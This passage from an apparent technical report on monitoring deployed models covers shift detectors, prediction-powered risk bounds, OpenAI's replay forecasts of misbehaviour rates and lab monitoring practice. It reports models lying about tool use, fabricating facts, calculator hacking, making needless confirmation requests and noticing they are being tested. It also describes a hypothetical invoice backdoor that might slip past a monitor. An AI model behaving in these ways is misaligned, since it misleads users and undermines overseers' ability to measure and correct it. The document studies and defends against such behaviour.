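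The experiments used classifiers on data where accuracy was known to fall, with the false alarm rate set at 10%. With windows of 50 inputs, D3M detected 99% of shifts in tissue slides from different hospitals, 74% in a re-collected set of photographs and 69% in heart disease records. The heart disease result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron, an older method that needs the training data and retrains models at every check, had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of the nine combinations of dataset and window size.

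The most relevant test of how detectors respond to harmless change used hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other detectors. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, was less accurate on older patients, and every method raised alarms, so that test does not show an advantage for D3M.

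This study did not monitor any language models. With free text, an operator would first have to decide what counts as disagreement between two replies, since two correct answers can use different words. D3M would also be a poor defence against the invoice backdoor if the trigger phrase took effect in the earlier layers. The alternatives share those layers and differ only in the last one, so they might all approve the invoice.

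### Monitoring with a few correct answers

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes the running test from the section on thresholds, which combines a few correct answers with many automatic judgements. Another model, or even the monitored model itself, supplies provisional answers for unlabelled inputs. The labelled inputs then correct its bias. In the simplest version,

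estimated error = judge's estimate on unlabelled inputs + (true error − judge's estimate) on labelled inputs

Suppose the judge marks 8% of the unlabelled replies as wrong. It marks 7% of the labelled replies as wrong, but 10% are actually wrong. The estimated error rate is then 8 + (10 − 7) = 11%. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, so the method needs no assumption about the judge's quality. However, the labelled replies must be a random sample of each period's traffic, so replies that users chose to complain about can't serve as the labelled set.

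At each step, the program calculates a lower limit on the average error since deployment began. It raises an alarm if this exceeds an upper limit on the error in the reference set plus a tolerance. The limits account for repeated checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, no matter how the traffic changes. This is the only method here whose guarantee concerns harm itself, and it covers mistakes in both familiar and new computation.

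The gain from unlabelled inputs was modest. In the question-answering experiment described earlier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the combined method raised the alarm at step 500 and the method using only labels at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adaptive weight on its answers, the alarm came at step 450. In an image experiment, the average passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the method using only labels at about step 800, while a method without any labels never raised one in the period tested.

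Averaging the error rate over the whole deployment delays alarms after a long good period. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 333 steps to pass a limit of 15%, not counting any extra time for statistical uncertainty. If the jump came after only 100 steps, it would take 33.

Rare harm is harder to measure, because showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies takes about 30,000 labelled replies with no cases among them. People can label enough replies to track a common error, but not most of the misbehaviour that OpenAI measures in ChatGPT.

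### OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues used automatic graders instead of human labels, and tried to estimate rates of misbehaviour before release. They replayed real conversations up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding agents and conversations with attached files. A GPT-5 grader checked each final reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Nine were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty or harm to vulnerable users.

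For the nine kinds of disallowed content, the team compared these forecasts with those from a set of difficult prompts, chosen from real use because earlier models had answered them badly. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where they produced a rate of zero for every release and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the replays were correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

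A forecast that assumed no change from the previous release was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the rates of 11 of the 20 behaviours better than this forecast did, but their average score was no better. They did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

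| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the replays had predicted that it would almost disappear, so that forecast was 21 times too low.

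The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and do not treat the method's favourable comparison with those estimates (p = 0.047) as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the source of the prompts were the same, so any difference from the actual rates had to come mainly from the simulated environment. They isolated the effect of older prompts by comparing these replays with replays of GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about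 2.5. That figure includes any effect of having GPT-5.4 continue replies that GPT-5.2 had written, so that effect on these rates was limited.

The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between their software for generating replies and the production system, which they have since fixed. Tools remain difficult to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools. When that model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

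The replays also resembled real use in how often the model showed awareness of being tested. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be checked or scored in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% across groups of traditional evaluations. It stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment evaluations. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on both measures and on a third, in which a separate copy of the model tried to identify evaluations. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in these replays, which is easier than continuing another model's. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 used an older model's conversations, and its rate of stated awareness was also close to real use, at 2.7 per 100,000 replies compared with 2.2 in deployment.

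### What this implies for detecting shift

These results suggest that a test for changed prompts has limited value across successive releases of one chat service. Even a perfect test could not have warned OpenAI about the calculator forecast, because the main problem was the environment, not the prompts. Comparing a model's activations in replayed and real conversations might reveal a mismatch between environments if the operator matched the prompts first, but Williams and colleagues did not try this.

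When the team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. A clear shift in the prompts therefore made the forecasts less accurate, but the old traffic was still informative. The operator could not have used an alarm about such a shift to determine how much less accurate the forecasts were.

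The case for detecting new computation is stronger where replays have no data. The researchers warn that their results don't show robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as access to new tools. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. A sufficiently sensitive monitor that scores every real input could catch it.

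### After an alarm

An alarm should start an investigation. Suppose a monitor on the invoice service flags 400 inputs in a week.

1. Group the flagged inputs. The operator first checks whether the model version, prompt template or tools changed that week. If not, the next step is to sort the inputs by user, topic and active features. Perhaps 250 are variants of one user's template, and 150 are requests to summarise contracts, from 120 different users.
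2. Check the mechanism causally. Interventions on the model, with the controls described in the section on definitions, can show whether the contract summaries really depend on something new. Tools that turn activations into text can suggest what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked the findings with independent methods because the descriptions can be wrong.
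3. Grade the behaviour. The sample should come from all contract summaries, because the flagged ones are probably the strangest. The operator also needs to test cases where a suspected mechanism would give the wrong answer. For the phrase "as agreed last spring", that means adding it to invoices that the model ought to reject. If this reveals serious harm, the operator should restrict the service before going further.
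4. Extend the evaluation. New test prompts should cover the whole group and not just copy the flagged examples. The operator should fix the grading instructions before counting anything, as Williams and colleagues do for each new misbehaviour they track, and then use the same instructions on later traffic.
5. Re-estimate the rate. The overall limit is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of traffic multiplied by the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour.

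If contract summaries make up 2% of traffic and 150 graded summaries contain no misbehaviour, the upper limit on the group's misbehaviour rate is 2%, which adds 400 per million to the overall limit. If 3,000 graded summaries contain none, the group adds 20 per million. Once reviewers are satisfied that the model handles the summaries properly, the operator can add some of them to the reference set and recalibrate the monitor.

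Alarms can also guide which replies to grade in ordinary weeks. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of traffic, and graders find 20 harmful replies among 1,000 flagged ones and none among 1,000 others. The estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 200 per million. But the upper limit for unflagged traffic is about 3,000 per million, so the operator can't claim an overall rate near 200 per million. Grading 100,000 unflagged replies without finding harm would reduce that limit to 30 per million. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, which deliberately samples more of the risky conversations and corrects for this when calculating the rate.

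### Current use in laboratories

AI companies mostly use internal signals to look for and explain misbehaviour, a narrower aim than finding every kind of untested computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that can help safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

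In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company monitors internal use of its models first with probes on activations. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which can measure its sensitivity to kinds of misbehaviour that staff have already seen or imagined. It also audits current internal traffic, where it might find other kinds.
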